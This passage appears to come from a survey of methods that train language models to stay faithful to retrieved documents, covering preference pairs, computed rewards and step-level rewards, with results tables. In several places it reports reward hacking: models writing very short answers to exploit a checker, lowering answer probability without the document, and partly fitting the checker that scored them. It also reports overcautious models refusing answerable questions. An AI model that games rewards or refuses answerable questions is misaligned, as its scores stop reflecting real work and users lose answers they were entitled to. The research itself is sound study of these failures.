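Swapping names produces some odd documents. A passage about the action film *Pulimurugan* contains the phrase "non-stop country music sequences" because the program replaced "action" with "country music" throughout. Another passage says that Dan Romer composed the score of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* but twice praises Williams' music. A model that answers "John Williams" there counts as stubborn, although the passage partly supports that answer.

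A real article about a change usually explains it. The report on Peru's new president, for example, describes a runoff and an inauguration, and such details might make a model more likely to accept the news. If so, tests with swapped passages underestimate how faithful models are to real documents. In other ways the benchmark is too easy. Its passages always contain an answer, so a model trained on the pairs doesn't learn to decline when the answer is missing. The answer is also always a short name, so a model could do well by copying the name from the most relevant sentence, a weakness that later tests examine. Real searches also return several pages, which may contradict each other.

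In ConFiQA, the passage is always the source to follow. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) opens with two answers that were faithful to retrieved pages, but one page was a forum joke and the other a satirical article. The model's own knowledge conflicted with the pages, but its answers didn't show this. The paper argues against methods that fix which source to follow before the question is known. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method extensively in ordinary retrieval.

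### Pairs for citations and refusals

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) presents Trust-Align, a method that deals with longer answers that must cite their sources and with questions that the documents can't answer. Song and colleagues took about 10,000 questions from three public datasets and paired them with different combinations of relevant and irrelevant documents, producing about 70,000 question-and-document sets.

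If the documents support at least one of the known correct claims, the question counts as answerable, and GPT-4 writes the preferred answer by joining the claims and their citations. Otherwise the preferred answer is a standard refusal. To get the rejected answers, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and collected its mistakes on the 70,000 sets. The model made about 41,000 mistakes, including wrong claims, answers without support, needless refusals and bad citations. They used the more severe half to make about 19,000 training pairs.

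The main score averages three things: whether the model answers or refuses when it should, whether it gives the correct claims that the documents contain, and whether its citations support what it says. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Llama-3-8B scored 39.4 with two worked examples in its prompt, 66.5 after SFT and 69.2 after DPO. The prompted model scored so low because it answered only 1.5% of the questions, although the documents contained answers to 64%. Over nine models and three datasets, DPO beat SFT in 26 of 27 comparisons, but its average lead was only 2.6 points.

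SFT therefore produced most of the improvement here, about nine tenths of it for Llama-3-8B on ASQA. In Bi and colleagues' experiment, SFT had almost no effect, and this contrast strengthens the suspicion that something was wrong with their SFT run. But the tasks also differ. Good examples may be enough to teach a model how to cite and refuse, while teaching it to override a strong memory may depend more on showing it the unwanted answer marked as worse.

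Song and colleagues also tried a simpler source of pairs, in which GPT-4 repeatedly finds and corrects errors in an answer. Llama-2-7B scored 66.2 on ASQA with these pairs and 67.5 with Trust-Align's. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, the difference was about four points. Constructing the pairs carefully therefore helped, but the simpler pairs gave most of the benefit.

Training on unanswerable questions had a much larger effect. Without them, the trained Llama models answered every question on ASQA, whether or not the documents supported an answer. But training on them could make the models too cautious on unfamiliar material. On ExpertQA, which was not used in training, Llama-3-8B scored 54.9, slightly above a prompted GPT-4, yet it answered only 16% of the questions. About 31% were answerable, judging by the score of another model that answers everything, so Llama-3-8B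 must have declined at least nearly half of the answerable questions.

### Pairs for incomplete and noisy retrieval

*PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into three kinds of pairs. For the first two kinds, ChatGPT-3.5 generated the preferred answers, with the known short answers given as hints. Wu and colleagues kept only the answers that included every known short answer, and corrected the citations using a model that judges whether one text supports another.

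In completeness pairs, the rejected answer comes from a model that saw only some of the useful documents and so missed part of the answer. In noise pairs, the prompt also contains four useless documents, which caused the model to miss something in the rejected answer. Citation pairs contrast a wrong citation with its correction. Training uses 47,712 pairs in all, after an initial round of SFT on 58,858 examples.

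For Llama-2-7B, SFT raised the combined citation score on ASQA from 26 to 73, and the pairs raised it to 77. The share of correct short answers rose from 35.6% to 38.0% with SFT and to 46.2% with all three kinds of pairs, so most of that gain came from the pairs. This measure accepts a correct answer from any source, so a model also gets credit for answers it learned in training that the documents don't contain.

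The most surprising result is about the order of training. The table shows the share of correct short answers on ASQA after training that used the same completeness and noise pairs in different ways.

| Training after SFT | Correct short answers |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| Completeness pairs only | 44.0% |
| Noise pairs only | 25.9% |
| Both kinds mixed together | 33.7% |
| Noise, then completeness | 44.7% |
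| Completeness, then noise | 46.4% |

Training on the 13,399 noise pairs alone left the model worse than before, even though their preferred answers had passed the same filter as the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model must learn to use documents before it can learn to ignore some of them. Whatever the reason, the result is good evidence that the choice and order of pairs can matter more than their number.

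Wu and colleagues also ran SFT on the preferred answers from the same two sets. Training on the completeness answers raised the score slightly, to 38.9%, and then training on the noise answers lowered it to 32.2%. DPO on the same two sets, in the same order, produced the best result in the table. This SFT run clearly changed the model, unlike the one on ConFiQA, so it is better evidence that training on the rejected answers helps.

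### Pairs that favour the true answer

Preference pairs can also train a model to rely less on its documents. In *RPO*, Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) ask a model each question twice, with and without retrieved passages. They keep the questions where exactly one answer is correct and mark that answer as preferred. Suppose a newer model correctly answers without retrieval that Fujimori is president of Peru, but answers Boluarte when given an old page that names her. Fujimori is then the preferred answer, and Boluarte, the answer faithful to the page, is rejected.

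Yan and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO doesn't suit such pairs. The prompt term in its derivation cancels only if both answers have the same prompt, but here one answer came from the question alone and the other from the question with passages. Their loss therefore adds a term inside the DPO bracket:

$$\pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(D\mid x)}$$

D stands for the retrieved passages, |D| for their length, and x for the question. The sign is positive when the answer based on the passages is better and negative when the answer from memory is better. Training therefore makes the passages themselves more probable when they led to the right answer and less probable when they misled the model.

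On Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B was right 22.0% of the time with retrieval alone, 36.0% after SFT, 43.5% after DPO and 45.3% with the extra loss term. For one dataset, Yan and colleagues also tested the models with only incorrect passages. The untrained model was right 18.6% of the time, the DPO model 19.3% and the model with the extra loss term 23.5%. A perfectly faithful model would score close to zero on this test, so the trained models' higher scores show that they were less faithful.

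Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build similar pairs in *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection*, but they train the model to read both answers, each with an explanation, and choose between them. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and compared them with the known correct ones. It got one answer right and one wrong on 3,756 of the 11,756 questions.

### Contrasts written by the model itself

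In *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025), Llama-3-8B writes its own training data. Each item begins with a passage, a question and a correct answer from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset. The model paraphrases the correct answer and then writes three bad answers. One adds information that the passage lacks, another contradicts the passage, and the third draws on the passage but doesn't answer the question.

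Fu doesn't use DPO. The training compares the model's internal representations of the answers, each of which is a list of numbers read off at the answer's last token. Let s₊ be the similarity between the correct answer and its paraphrase, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the similarities between the correct answer and the bad ones. The loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

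where τ controls how strongly small differences count. With τ = 0.1, a paraphrase at 0.8 and three bad answers at 0.6, the loss is 0.34. If the bad answers move away to 0.2, it falls to 0.007.

On ECARE_KRE, a test in which misleading passages contradict common knowledge, training raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 57.3% to 76.0%. The best competing method, which changes only the decoding, reached 69.8%. The lead was smaller on the similar COSE_KRE test, at 54.2% against 52.9%. Training also lowered scores on general reasoning tests by up to two points.

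Fu generated 12,000 items, but performance peaked with only 1,000 of them. This is direct evidence that such training doesn't need a large dataset, at least for one 8-billion-parameter model and tests whose answers follow either the passage or common knowledge. It doesn't show that 1,000 items would be enough for long answers with citations.

### Labels on sentences and words

Long answers usually mix correct and incorrect sentences. If the preferred answer has nine supported sentences and one false one, ordinary DPO rewards the false sentence too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence and trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

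Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, train a model to predict whether each token in a summary is faithful to the document. Their training data consists of summaries into which a language model has inserted errors, such as "October" in place of "November". They adjust only a small set of added weights and keep the original ones fixed. They then discard the part that makes the predictions and let the adjusted model write summaries in the usual way. The model's writing improves even though, as in Fu's method, it was trained only to tell faithful text from unfaithful text, not to write faithful answers.

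Huang and colleagues tested the method on 11 summarisation datasets not used in training, with a checker scoring each sentence. The method had the best average across three models, ahead of SFT and DPO. It came first on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and close to first on Llama-3.1-8B. Using one label for the whole summary did not bring a similar benefit. Huang and colleagues report that shorter, more cautious summaries don't fully explain the gains.

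They also varied the labels. The proportion of good to bad tokens had little effect, but training on good tokens alone was clearly worse than training on a similar number of both. Random labels badly hurt the Llama and Gemma models, but Qwen3-8B was still better than before training, even though random labels contain no information about faithfulness. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence for the quality of the training data unless the experiment includes a comparison with random labels.

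### Dataset sizes and sources of labels

The datasets differ more than tenfold in size, and software did the ranking in all of those used for training.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human checking cited by Tian and colleagues | 505 biographies | Professional fact-checkers, at about $2,000 |
| Tian and colleagues, biographies | Up to 13,320 pairs | A small model that compares claims with Wikipedia |
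| Tian and colleagues, medical answers | Up to 13,500 pairs | The same |
| Bi and colleagues | Number of pairs not reported; 18,000 items in the benchmark | The swapped fact |
| Song and colleagues | About 19,000 pairs | Known answers and a model that checks support |
| Wu and colleagues | 47,712 pairs, plus 58,858 SFT examples | Known answers and a model that checks support |
| Weng and colleagues | 3,756 pairs before augmentation | GPT-3.5, using known answers |
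| Fu | 12,000 items, of which 1,000 were enough | The instructions for writing good and bad answers |

These sizes can't be compared directly, because the tasks and starting models differ, but they do show that nobody has to pay people to compare answers one pair at a time. Most of these datasets are cheap because other people had already done the expensive work. ASQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD contain answers that people wrote or marked, and Wikidata's volunteers had already recorded the facts that Bi and colleagues swapped. A hospital or law firm that wanted to train a model on its own documents would usually have no such answers, so it would have to pay for them or trust a checker to supply the labels.

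## Experiments that train on a computed reward for the answer

Reinforcement learning needs only a program that can score the model's own answers, without any prepared pairs. The program may look for a known answer, run a checker, or measure how much the context changed the model's probabilities. Some experiments remove part of the reward, which gives fairly direct evidence of how much careful reward design matters.

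### An entailment model as the reward

This approach is older than GRPO. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarising models with a checker's score as the reward. They worked mainly with XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. Maynez and colleagues had found that the rest of the article supports only about 20% of these summaries, so a model trained on them by SFT also learns to add unsupported details.

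The checker was an 11-billion-parameter model that judges whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to entailment, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)\right] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]$$

This is the usual penalised objective with different weights. According to the solution derived earlier, the ideal model multiplies the old probability of each summary by P raised to the power (1 − α)/α, which is 9 at α = 0.1 and 4 at α = 0.2. A summary that the checker rates at 50% therefore becomes about 200 times less probable relative to one rated at 90% when α = 0.1, and about 10 times less probable when α = 0.2.

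Three readers also judged each of 100 summaries per method. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Training | Checker finds support | Readers find support | Readers find the important information | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| SFT on summaries that the checker accepts | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
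| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The same checker was much more useful as a reward than as a filter on the training examples. But it accepted 95% of the best model's summaries, while the readers, who were told to reject even slight deviations, accepted only 57%. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most readers had rejected, and 28 of them contained small additions such as a name, a number or a job title. One described Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador, although the article named him without giving his job. The checker had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on its own memory, the same fault that the training was meant to correct.

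Roit and colleagues also looked at how summaries changed during training. Of 60 cases where the checker's verdict changed, usually from unsupported to supported, 27 involved dropping a detail and 13 replacing one with a broader phrase. The smallest model shortened its summaries too much, to half the length of the originals.

### Scoring long answers through short ones

One way to avoid a fallible checker is to ask questions with short answers that a program can compare with the correct answer. CANOE, the method in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses 10,000 such questions. The researchers took facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write the passages and questions. Of the questions, 2,000 have a plain passage, 2,000 need several steps, 1,000 mix passages from different facts, and 5,000 have a false name in place of the true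 one.

The difficulty is that a model trained only to produce short answers may forget how to write long ones. Si and colleagues therefore have the model write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, and then a short answer of a few words. The reward is the sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{proxy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy part requires the short answer to match the known one exactly, and the format part requires the right tags around each piece. To score the long answer, the program gives the model the question again with the long answer in place of the passage. Suppose the long answer to the Peru question is "Keiko Fujimori became president of Peru in July 2026." If the model answers "Keiko Fujimori" when given only this sentence and the question, the long answer scores 1.

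This test is easy to run because nothing has to judge the long answer itself, but a model that remembers the right short answer could pass with almost any long one. The false passages partly solve this problem, because the name the model remembers is then wrong. When Si and colleagues replaced them with true ones, the share of correct short answers fell from 67.7% to 62.6%, and the share of long answers without unsupported statements fell from 74.6% to 69.7%. The test also misses errors elsewhere in the long answer. "Keiko Fujimori became president in July 2026 with 80% of the vote" would pass even if the article gave a different vote share.

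CANOE raised the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on all 11 tasks, four of which are averaged into one row of the table. The table shows the share of replies that contain the expected answer for short-answer tasks, and the share in which a separate checker finds every statement supported for long-answer tasks.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | After CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, passages with swapped facts | 58.2% | 80.9% | 42.7% |
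| FiQA, the same questions with true passages | 59.3% | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| CNQ, search questions with swapped answers | 45.2% | 73.4% | 55.9% |
| FaithEval, multiple choice with false passages | 52.0% | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Four question sets with retrieved passages | 44.8% | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| XSum, summaries | 64.2% | 74.4% | 80.7% |
| WikiLarge, simplified text | 77.1% | 84.4% | 88.1% |
| CLAPNQ, long answers | 58.5% | 64.9% | 70.3% |

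The small model's average across the rows rose from 57.4% to 73.6%, passing the 65.3% average of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The small model's lead comes from the first four rows. Three of those use false passages, as does half of its training data, and ConFiQA and FiQA draw on the same 41 Wikidata relations as CANOE's questions. GPT-4o remained ahead on ordinary retrieval and all three long tasks.

Si and colleagues emphasise a larger gain of 22.6 points, measured by counting short answers only if they match exactly. Part of that gain came from a change in the form of the answers. Exact matches on FiQA rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, although 59.3% of the untrained model's replies already contained the right answer.

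The reward contributed something that the data alone did not, since SFT on the same 10,000 questions left the average at 56.4%, slightly below the untrained model. Plain GRPO, which rewarded only short answers, achieved about three quarters of CANOE's gain in exact matches on short tasks. But it made the long answers much worse, because the model began to copy pieces of the context instead of following the instructions. GPT-4o's rating of their quality fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, while CANOE raised it to 79.7. Plain GRPO removes both the long answer and its reward, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the proxy score and how much from having the model keep writing long answers.

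### Rewards for citations and refusals

All of CANOE's questions have answers in their passages, so the training never rewards the model for declining to answer. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards for refusals and citations in its method, Ground-GRPO. The questions come from Song and colleagues' Trust-Align dataset, which already includes answers and labels for whether the documents are sufficient to answer each question.

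The first stage uses 300 answerable questions. A statement earns 0.5 if it contains a known answer, another 0.5 if its citation supports it, and −0.5 if the citation is wrong. A correct statement with a bad citation therefore earns nothing, the same as a wrong statement. Answers also earn points for using the required format, and an answer in the wrong format can earn only a partial format score.

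The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. If the documents are insufficient, a reply that closely resembles the standard refusal earns up to 1. If they are sufficient, any attempt at an answer earns 0.5, plus points for its content. Suppose the model can give one correct, well-cited statement when the documents are sufficient, and let s be the probability that they are. Answering then earns 1.5s on average and refusing earns 1 − s, so answering has the higher expected reward when s is above 40%. Even if the answer would be wrong, attempting one has the higher expected reward when s is above two thirds, because the attempt itself earns 0.5. The size of the reward for an attempt therefore determines how readily the model should refuse.

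Training in two stages worked better than either stage alone in most of the tests. Sim and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched on, on ExpertQA, a question set outside the training data. Its combined score for answers, refusals and citations was 42.2 before training, 37.8 after the first stage alone, 44.5 after the second alone and 52.6 after both. The model answered 83% of the questions before training, 99% after the first stage alone and 53% after both. Sim and colleagues removed whole stages rather than individual parts of the reward, so how much the citation points contributed is unknown.

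They also compared the method with training on GPT-4's answers. In this comparison, the models answer without written reasoning, and the scores combine the same three things.

| Model and test | Ground-GRPO, up to 3,300 questions | SFT, about 10,000 examples | SFT and DPO, about 27,000 examples and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 68.8 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, QAMPARI | 44.0 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
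| Qwen3-8B, ELI5 | 54.7 | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 54.5 | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QAMPARI | 14.6 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 24.4 | 44.1 | 47.9 |

With about an eighth of the data, training Qwen3-8B on the reward gave competitive results on ASQA and clearly better results on ELI5, which needs long explanations. The results were much worse on QAMPARI, where answers are lists. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the reward failed on every dataset. That model had answered only 1% to 4% of the questions before training, and afterwards it answered all of them, including those whose answers weren't in the documents.

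The order of the stages may explain why the same reward produced a reckless model here and a cautious one in the other case. The first stage never rewards refusals, so the Llama model may have stopped refusing altogether, leaving the refusal reward with nothing to reinforce. Models that had first learned from GPT-4's answers, and so already knew how to refuse, did not fail in this way.

### Rewarding an answer that depends on the document

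A known answer in the reply doesn't prove that the model used the document, since it may have remembered the answer. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward answers that become more probable when the document is present. Let D be all the retrieved documents, D⁺ those that support the answer, q the question and T the number of tokens in answer y. The program removes each supporting document in turn and finds the removal that hurts most:

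$$E(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid q,D) - \min_{d\in D^+}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid q,D\setminus\{d\})$$

The reward is E/√T if E is above 1, and 0 otherwise. If the article raises the probability of "Keiko Fujimori" from 1% to 90%, E is log 90, or 4.5. With four tokens (T = 4), the reward is 4.5/√4, or 2.25. The article makes "Dina Boluarte" less probable, so E is negative and the reward is 0.

The method needs no checker, but it needs labels showing which documents support the answer. Tan and colleagues took their questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two public datasets that include such labels. They began with SFT on 74,109 examples and chose the questions for reinforcement learning from a pool of about 10,000. In a combined version, they rescaled the rewards within each group to run from 0 to 1, then set the reward to 0 for any reply that didn't contain the known answer.

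PRGB is the clearest test of faithfulness, and it uses placeholders to keep models from answering from memory. The table shows PRGB accuracy after training with each part of the reward.

| Model | SFT only | Known answer | Likelihood | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning | 84.7% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, without | 74.1% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with written reasoning | 84.5% | 85.9% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
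| Qwen3-30B, without | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 79.3% |

Tan and colleagues describe a margin of over three points in every comparison, but the lead over the simple known-answer reward in these results is 0 to 3.6 points. Using both parts beat the known-answer reward in all four cases, by 1.0 to 3.0 points. The likelihood reward therefore helps, but the known-answer reward alone provides between a quarter and three quarters of the improvement over SFT.

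Training with the likelihood reward was also sensitive to the length correction and the KL penalty. Without a length correction, the model wrote repetitive answers until it reached the length limit. Dividing by the length T stopped it from learning to write longer answers, but dividing by √T worked. Tan and colleagues also tried four KL penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 0.05. Each time, training collapsed within 20 steps, with falling rewards and garbled or repetitive text, so they removed the penalty.

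They argue that the penalty conflicts with a reward for making answers more probable. But every reward makes some answers more probable, so this can't be the whole explanation. More unusually, the program computes the reward from the model being trained, so the reward for a given answer changes as the model does. The theory of the best model under a KL penalty assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't cover this case.

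A model can also raise this reward by making its answers less probable without the document, which doesn't by itself help the user. This happened in training, where the probability of the answers with all the documents levelled off but their probability without the key document kept falling. The harm appears to have been small, because the model's accuracy on questions without documents hardly changed.

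### Combining support with correctness

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, return to an entailment model but add a reward for correct answers. They trained models to diagnose heart disease from hospital records, with 3,700 cases for training and 1,000 for testing, and to answer multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. Each reply contains an explanation, and the checker compares this explanation with the evidence. The reward is

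$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + 2\cdot\frac{g+1}{2}, \qquad g = P(\text{entailed}) - P(\text{contradicted})$$

The last term is g + 1. An explanation that goes from clearly contradicted to clearly supported gains 2 points, while getting every diagnosis right adds 1 point.

A full hospital record is too long for the checker, so the program pairs the patient's main complaint and history with one other section at a time, such as the physical exam or a scan report. It keeps the score furthest from zero as g. If the pairing with the exam scores 0.90 and the pairing with the scan report scores −0.85, g is 0.90, and the contradiction has no effect on the reward.

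The table shows how removing the support term changes the results. Each cell gives an accuracy score for the top three diagnoses, followed by the average support score.

| Model | Before training | Format and correctness only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 / 45.3 | 57.5 / 56.4 | 54.5 / 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 / 34.3 | 49.7 / 39.4 | 46.8 / 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 / 21.5 | 54.2 / 25.8 | 49.3 / 38.0 |

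Rewarding correctness alone produced the most accurate diagnoses but only about a quarter to a third of the gain in support, so most of that gain depends on the support term. Adding the term lowered accuracy by an amount that Tamo and colleagues call small, but Gemma-3-12B lost 4.9 of the 7.7 points it had gained from training on correctness.

The checker that gave the reward also measured the support. When Tamo and colleagues repeated the measurement with a different checker, all five trained models still improved, but less. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose by up to 30 points with the original checker and by at most 16 with the new one. They suggest that the new checker was weaker because it had no medical training. The models may also have partly learned to satisfy the original checker.

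They also trained models with DPO on pairs ranked only by how well the evidence supported each answer, not by whether it was correct. All five models diagnosed more accurately when trained with the reward, but two of them gave much better-supported answers when trained on the pairs. For Gemma-3-27B, the support score was 62.5 with the pairs and 46.2 with the reward. The preferred answer in each pair came from whichever model had the best-supported answer, so some models were learning from better ones. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that a computed reward is always the better way to use a checker.

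On the bar exam, training raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that had support from 32.8% to 67.6%. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error for a test of 173 questions.

### A yes/no reward for factual answers

Chen and colleagues train models to give factual answers, using a yes/no reward based on whether an answer contradicts retrieved web pages. The models answer from memory, and only the checker has access to the web pages. The experiment is still relevant here because it compares a yes/no reward with a graded one on the same task.

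The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues used a reference answer to search the web in advance and stored up to 10 pages. During training, a program picked the eight stored passages that best matched the model's answer, and Qwen3-32B checked the whole answer at once for contradictions with those passages. This was two to four times faster than VeriScore, a graded alternative that splits the answer into claims and calculates the share that the pages support.

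The table gives error rates for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and for short answers it is the share of questions the model answers wrongly. The last column is a general helpfulness score from AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares replies to everyday requests.

| Training | Errors in long answers | Errors in short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
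| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Yes/no reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Chen and colleagues report that the yes/no reward cut errors by 39.3% in long answers and 54.4% in short ones. Its results differ from VeriScore's mostly on short answers. On short questions, the model improved mainly by declining to answer. After training, it said "I don't know" to 55% of the questions in PopQA, which are often about obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the ones it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

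Chen and colleagues also tried three rewards between the two. One turned VeriScore into a yes/no score with a cutoff at 0.5, another was the share of claims that the pages did not contradict, and the third had the checker rate the answer from 0 to 10. Each led to worse replies in general or was sensitive to style. So it mattered both that the score was yes/no and that the checker judged the answer as a whole.

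Even this simple reward needed a suitable KL penalty. In one test with a penalty of 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing very short answers, and a penalty of 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so the good scores on those tests partly reflect this stopping rule and not only the reward.

One could train for faithfulness by replacing the web pages with the context. The checker would also have to change, because it would still give a reward of 1 to a claim that the context neither supports nor contradicts.

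### One answer under different rewards

Suppose a model has the article about Peru's new president and answers: "Keiko Fujimori is the president of Peru. Her father Alberto was also president." The article does not mention her father, so it supports one of the two sentences, and a share-of-support reward gives 0.5. A yes/no reward that requires support for everything gives 0, while one that penalizes only contradictions gives 1. A rule that checks for the known answer also gives 1.

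For the likelihood reward, suppose each sentence has ten tokens, and the article raises the first sentence's log-probability from −10 to −2 and leaves the second sentence's at −6. E is then 8, and the reward is 8/√20, or about 1.79.

The table compares this answer with three others. If "She won the runoff in June" adds 6 to E, then "She won the runoff in May" might still add 3, because the article makes every word except the month more probable.

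| Answer | Share supported | Everything supported | Nothing contradicted | Known answer present | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keiko Fujimori is the president of Peru. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.53 |
| The same, and "She won the runoff in June." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.13 |
| The same, and "Her father Alberto was also president." | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.79 |
| The same, and "She won the runoff in May." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.46 |

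If these four answers formed a GRPO group, the model would learn nothing from the known-answer rule, because it gives all four the same reward. The share-of-support reward penalises a true addition as much as a false month, while the test for contradictions penalises only the false month.

Only the likelihood reward scores the fuller faithful answer above the bare one, but it also scores the answer with the false month above the one with the true addition. It measures how much an answer depends on the article, and an answer that misreports the article can still depend on it. Adding the known-answer rule doesn't help, since all four answers pass it. The rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 would even give the answer about her father a 0, the same score as an answer that named the wrong president.

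Multiplying the likelihood reward by the test that everything in an answer is supported would rank the four answers sensibly, with the fuller faithful answer first, the bare one second, and the other two at 0. But the test needs a checker, which the likelihood reward alone does not.

### Labels, checkers and settings

None of these methods needs people to compare answers, though most of them need something else that people or a stronger model must supply.

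| Method | Needed for the training questions | What scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | Articles, and a model that can already summarise | An 11-billion-parameter entailment model |
| Si and colleagues | Database facts, with passages written by GPT-4o | Exact matching and the model in training |
| Sim and colleagues | Known answers and labels for sufficient documents | Text matching and an entailment model |
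| Tan and colleagues | Labels for supporting documents, and known answers for the combined version | The model in training and text matching |
| Tamo and colleagues | Correct diagnoses or exam answers | A medical entailment model and a measure of similarity |
| Chen and colleagues | Reference answers for finding web pages | Qwen3-32B |

Roit and colleagues' method is the only one that a hospital or law firm with documents but no known answers could use with little change. However, the checker in that study accepted many summaries that careful readers did not.

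The evidence suggests that whether rewards need careful design depends on what the model has to write. In experiments by Si and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, simply checking short answers for the right name produced much of the improvement. For long answers and explanations, the same kind of check either made the writing worse or did little to make it better supported. More elaborate rewards did better there, but several worked only with particular settings, such as the √T in the likelihood reward or the strength of the KL penalty.

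## Experiments that reward each step of the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward for the final answer can't separate the good steps from the bad ones. Suppose the article reports that Fujimori won the runoff in June and took office in July. A model writes: "Fujimori took office in June. The president is therefore Keiko Fujimori." The answer is right, so GRPO gives every token the same positive advantage, and the update makes both the misreading and the name more likely. If someone later asks when Fujimori took office, the model may answer June.

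*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. An exam passage defines fraud as selling an item that you know to be defective while calling it sound. It then describes Wilton's sale of a bicycle with bad brakes as fraud, although he knew very little about the bicycle's condition. The model's first step stated that the sale fits the definition. Its second step identified the problem, and the model chose the right answer. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce both steps, including the mistaken first one.

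### How often right answers hide bad steps

Pham and colleagues collected reasoning chains from ten models on four public question sets. Two sets require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and two contain logic questions from exams. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 of the chains. Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This share could differ in ordinary use, because the annotators worked on chains on which three AI judges had disagreed.

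In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie and colleagues tested small reasoning models on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. For one of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B judged 67% of the answers faithful but only 6% of the reasoning chains free of unfaithful sentences. Some of those sentences hardly affect the answer. To find the ones that do, the researchers hid one sentence at a time, picked the one whose removal made the answer least probable, and then traced backwards from that sentence in the same way. Even when judged on these sentences alone, only 39% of the chains were fully faithful.

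They also tested whether such errors do harm. They took cases where the answer was right but a step was unfaithful, and had GPT-5.2 write five new questions around each unfaithful step. The DeepSeek model failed on 59% of the resulting test questions. However, they had told GPT-5.2 to include distractors, and from each set of five they kept only the question the model failed most often. Without equally tricky questions about steps the model got right, it is hard to say how many failures came from the original misreading.

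### Adding a step score to the reward

The most direct test of a step reward comes from Pham and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO. One version of each model earned a reward only for the answer, measured by its word overlap with the known answer (F1). The other version also earned the share of its steps that a checker found supported:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + F_1 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

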